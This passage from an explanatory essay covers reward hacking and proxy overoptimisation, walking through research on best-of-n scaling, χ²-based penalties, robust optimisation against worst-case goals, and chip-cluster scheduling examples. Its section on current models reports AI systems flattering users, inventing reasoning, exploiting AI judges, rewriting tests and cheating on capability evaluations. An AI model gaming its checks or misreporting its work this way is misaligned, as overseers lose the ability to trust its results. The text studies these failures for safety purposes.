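Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. This is better evidence than a curve fitted after all the results were known.

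They also connect the formula to Manheim and Garrabrant's classification. Mild random error in the proxy, as in the regressional variant, makes the true score rise more slowly than the proxy score but can't make it fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failures. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then reward answers that are far too long.

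A better proxy allows more optimisation. β fell smoothly as the reward models grew, so the true score reached a higher peak. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data, so an owner can't use their formula to calculate how many more comparisons would make a given amount of optimisation safe.

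The larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than the smaller one. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, reached their best true scores at almost the same distance. This seems to conflict with the traffic results, perhaps because both language models could already write most of the answers the proxy would reward, while small traffic agents couldn't learn to block the road. Two model sizes are too few to settle the question.

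The usual limit in this kind of training is a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that it had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. The penalised model ended up closer to the original, but at any given distance its true score was no higher than without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep the true score from falling after its peak but can't make the peak higher, and an owner who never sees the true score doesn't know where the peak is. An owner also can't use the same distance limit for reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further from the original for the same improvement.

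Collecting new feedback between rounds of training might raise the peak true score. If developers collect new judgments and train a new reward model in each of k rounds, the formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. With the values above and a total distance of 4, the predicted true score is 2.6 after one round of reinforcement learning and 4.0 after four. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds, but they did not test it.

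The rise and fall also occurs in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality, and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted there too. Both studies used an AI model to judge quality, so they don't measure any difference between that model's judgements and what people want. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned against relying on the formula once models can.

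### Measuring harm against ordinary behaviour

An owner who can't find the peak might settle for doing no worse than before. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this standard to define reward hacking. The definition compares policies with a reference policy, such as normal human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation with the true reward, r, is positive across the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. By this standard, choosing from 60,000 answers in the earlier table is wasteful but isn't reward hacking, because 0.66 is still better than zero.

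A high correlation between a proxy and the true reward doesn't prevent reward hacking. Suppose a manager picks at random from 100 schedules, of which 49 are useful and score 1 on both measures, and 50 are useless and score 0 on both. The last schedule fills the cluster with pointless jobs, so it scores 2 on the proxy but 0 on the true reward. The correlation is 0.92, yet a manager who maximises the proxy will always choose the last schedule. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example for language models, in which training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive.

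Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how the true reward can change:

change in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [change in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The formula measures both changes in units of standard deviation under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much more often particular situations and actions occur under the new policy than under the reference policy. The limit applies only if the reference policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy might do.

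| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | χ² | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's random choice | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always a useful schedule | 1 | 1 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
| Always the pointless jobs | 2 | 0 | 99 | −1.00 | −0.98 |

A program that maximises the guaranteed change will choose the useful schedules over the pointless jobs without access to the true reward. Someone still has to supply r, and estimating it requires some observations of the true reward under ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some problems no policy can raise the guarantee above zero, even though a better policy exists.

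### Similar choices, different results

The penalty that chatbot developers normally use measures how differently the new policy and the reference policy would act in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it is better to compare how often each policy reaches each situation. For example, the insulin agent chooses a dose every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If each dose is slightly too small and leaves the patient's glucose half a unit higher, with nothing to correct it, the level will be 144 units higher after a day. No single dose looks unusual, but the patient ends up in a state that the reference policy would almost never allow.

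For any penalty of the usual kind on actions, Laidlaw and colleagues can construct a problem in which a policy scores better after the penalty but does worse on the true reward. A penalty on situations is harder to calculate, because no simple formula gives how often each situation occurs. They estimate it by training another network to tell apart the experiences of the two policies being compared, and using its output.

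They also recommend χ² over the usual KL divergence because it penalises rare behaviour more heavily. If a new policy makes a behaviour 100 times as common, the χ² penalty reflects that ratio, while the KL penalty reflects only its logarithm, about 4.6.

For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising situations, since an answer doesn't affect the next prompt. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference to matter more for AI agents that use tools or hold long conversations. It already matters for a scheduler, because its current decisions determine which chips are free later.

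### What the limits saved and what they cost

Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties on traffic, the pandemic, insulin, a chatbot and a simple robot that waters tomatoes. The robot gets a high proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, which makes every tomato appear watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty strength, where higher is better.

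| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Best penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.94 |
| Best penalty on situations | −1.15 | −10.24 | −47.6 | 9.17 | Equivalent |
| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | Not tried |

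Without a limit, every agent did worse than the reference policy, but the best penalty on situations made them all do better than it. The penalty on actions also prevented the disasters, but in the pandemic and insulin tasks it brought almost no improvement over the reference policy.

The best penalty on situations achieved about 84% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave in traffic and 86% for insulin, but only 21% in the pandemic. The pandemic reference policy imitated a mix of real governments' strategies and hand-written ones, and the best policies may have been very different from all of them. The tomato robot did better with the penalty than with training on the true reward, so the bottom row isn't a strict upper limit.

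The chatbot improved very little. In comparisons judged by another AI model, its answers beat the original chatbot's 52.8% of the time with the χ² penalty and 51.5% with the usual one, where 50% would mean no improvement. One of the five runs with the usual penalty fell to 12%. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the chatbot on the reward model that represented the true objective, because they found that enough optimisation could exploit that model too.

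The researchers also found the best strength for each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a real owner often can't do. In traffic, setting the penalty too weak did far more harm than setting it too strong. Making the best χ² penalty four times weaker lowered the true reward from −1.15 to −54.35, while making it five times stronger lowered it only to −1.85, which was still better than the reference policy. Too strong a penalty would therefore be the safer mistake in traffic, but not necessarily for insulin, where a penalty five times too strong gave −113.3, well below the reference policy.

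A usable rule may be to set the strength of the χ² penalty to one-fifth of the proxy reward's standard deviation under ordinary behaviour. That strength worked best in all four simulators other than the chatbot, but Laidlaw and colleagues tried only a handful of strengths in each, so the agreement could be partly luck.

### Training against the worst plausible goal

A correlation between a proxy and the true reward doesn't identify the true reward, because many different goals could produce the same number. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, therefore train an agent against whichever of those goals would make its current policy look worst. They find a formula for this worst case, and the agent's task becomes to maximise

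r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²),

where P is the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Subtracting P² means that the agent doesn't pay for the part of its departure that the higher proxy reward accounts for. In the example of 100 schedules, this raises the guaranteed gain from always choosing a useful schedule from 0.60 to 0.72 standard deviations.

The correlation provides no information about situations that the reference policy never reaches, and the worst goal can be arbitrarily bad there, so an agent should avoid these situations. Liu and colleagues found that agents trained by the earlier method still visited some of them, because the network that estimates how often each situation occurs had been trained too little. Training it for longer reduced the problem without changing the objective.

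A second version assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of features the designers can list, such as speed, acceleration and the gaps between cars. The designers don't know the weights, so the agent prepares for the worst weights consistent with the correlation. This also lets them see which feature is most likely to suffer if an agent exploits the proxy.

Liu and colleagues assumed a correlation of 0.3 for traffic, 0.4 for the tomato robot and the chatbot, 0.7 for the pandemic and 0.9 for insulin. Across the tests, their agents scored higher than those of Laidlaw and colleagues under the worst plausible goal, and were competitive with them on the true reward. In the chatbot test, their method also did better in the worst case than a method that combines several reward models.

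For traffic and the pandemic, Liu and colleagues also drew 1,000 possible sets of weights at each of several correlations. The general version had the highest average reward and the least variation over a wide range of correlations. The version with listed features did best at some correlations, such as about 0.3 in traffic, but lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from the list. They used only the general version for insulin and the chatbot, because each had only one feature.

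An agent trained for the worst case can be expected to do better in it, so the more useful result is that this training seems to have reduced performance on the actual goal very little. But there is no established way to choose r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that without knowing r, people can't be sure which worst case is meaningful. An owner who assumes r is 0.9 when it is really 0.3 has prepared only for goals that closely resemble the proxy.

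### Cheating by current models

The traffic and insulin agents were tiny by current standards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) surveys newer systems and attributes reward hacking to three forces. Developers compress complicated human aims into a simple score, training strongly optimises that score, and the model and its evaluator adapt to each other in ways that can preserve shared blind spots. Because of the compression, a valid proof and a fabricated one can get the same score, just as useful and pointless jobs can when a cluster is judged by occupancy.

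The survey describes increasingly serious kinds of exploitation. A model may pad its answers or flatter the user, invent reasoning to support a guess, or exploit the biases of an AI judge. A model that can use tools may rewrite the tests that check its work. A scheduler with similar access could change how the cluster logs idle chips, which would defeat any target based on those logs.

Wang and colleagues overstate the risk from any particular proxy when they call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising a compressed objective. Four of the nine proxies that Pan and colleagues tested did no damage as the networks grew. Wang and colleagues offer a hypothesis that organises other researchers' findings but doesn't predict when a given proxy will fail. They also cite evidence that models trained on harmless-looking shortcuts can go on to take shortcuts in other tasks and hide what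 they are doing. If this is common, an owner can't make a model safe just by repairing each flawed test after the model has exploited it.

Cheating made it hard for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to measure how capable one model was. In a June 2026 report, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete it 50% of the time. The estimate is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers neither figure robust. Anyone who plans around the model's abilities therefore has to know how the evaluators treated cheating. A result for one model can't show whether stronger optimisation causes more cheating.

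### From a simulator to a chip cluster

None of these experiments tested an allocator in real use, where people can catch some failures sooner. In the simulations, failures continued for as long as the training run lasted. A real driver stuck on a slip road would complain within minutes, and an engineer can restart a job that a scheduler has delayed. But the researchers knew the true reward exactly, so they could tell when something had gone wrong, whereas a company may not learn for years which research was worth running.

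Something very similar to the merging-cars example can happen in a cluster. Suppose a large job needs 64 free chips, and a scheduler is scored on the average speed of the jobs it has started. It can keep its score high by giving every free chip to small jobs while the large one waits. If human operators hold chips back for the large job in 5% of scheduling rounds, and the job starts whenever they do, it waits 20 rounds on average. A program that holds chips back in 1% of rounds makes almost the same choices, but the job waits 100 rounds on average. A penalty for differing from the operators' actions would therefore be small. Comparing waiting times with last month's would reveal the problem at once, even if nobody had defined useful work.

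A central planning program needs a different kind of limit, because it can jump straight to an extreme plan without learning gradually. In the earlier example, leaving serving out of the formula moved the program from 20 training runs and 60 serving units to 50 runs and no serving, which cut the plan's real value from 180 to 150. If the owner forbids the program to cut any use by more than 10% a week, it can move only as far as 23 training runs and 54 serving units in the first week. That plan is worth 177, so the mistake lowers the value by 3 that week instead of 30.

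The same rule delays the gains if the formula is right. If a training run is really worth 5, dropping serving at once would raise the total from 220 to 250, but the limited plan reaches only 223 in the first week. The rule also protects customers only if someone checks on them and corrects the formula. Otherwise the program cuts serving by another 10% every week, and after three months only about 15 of the 60 serving units are left.
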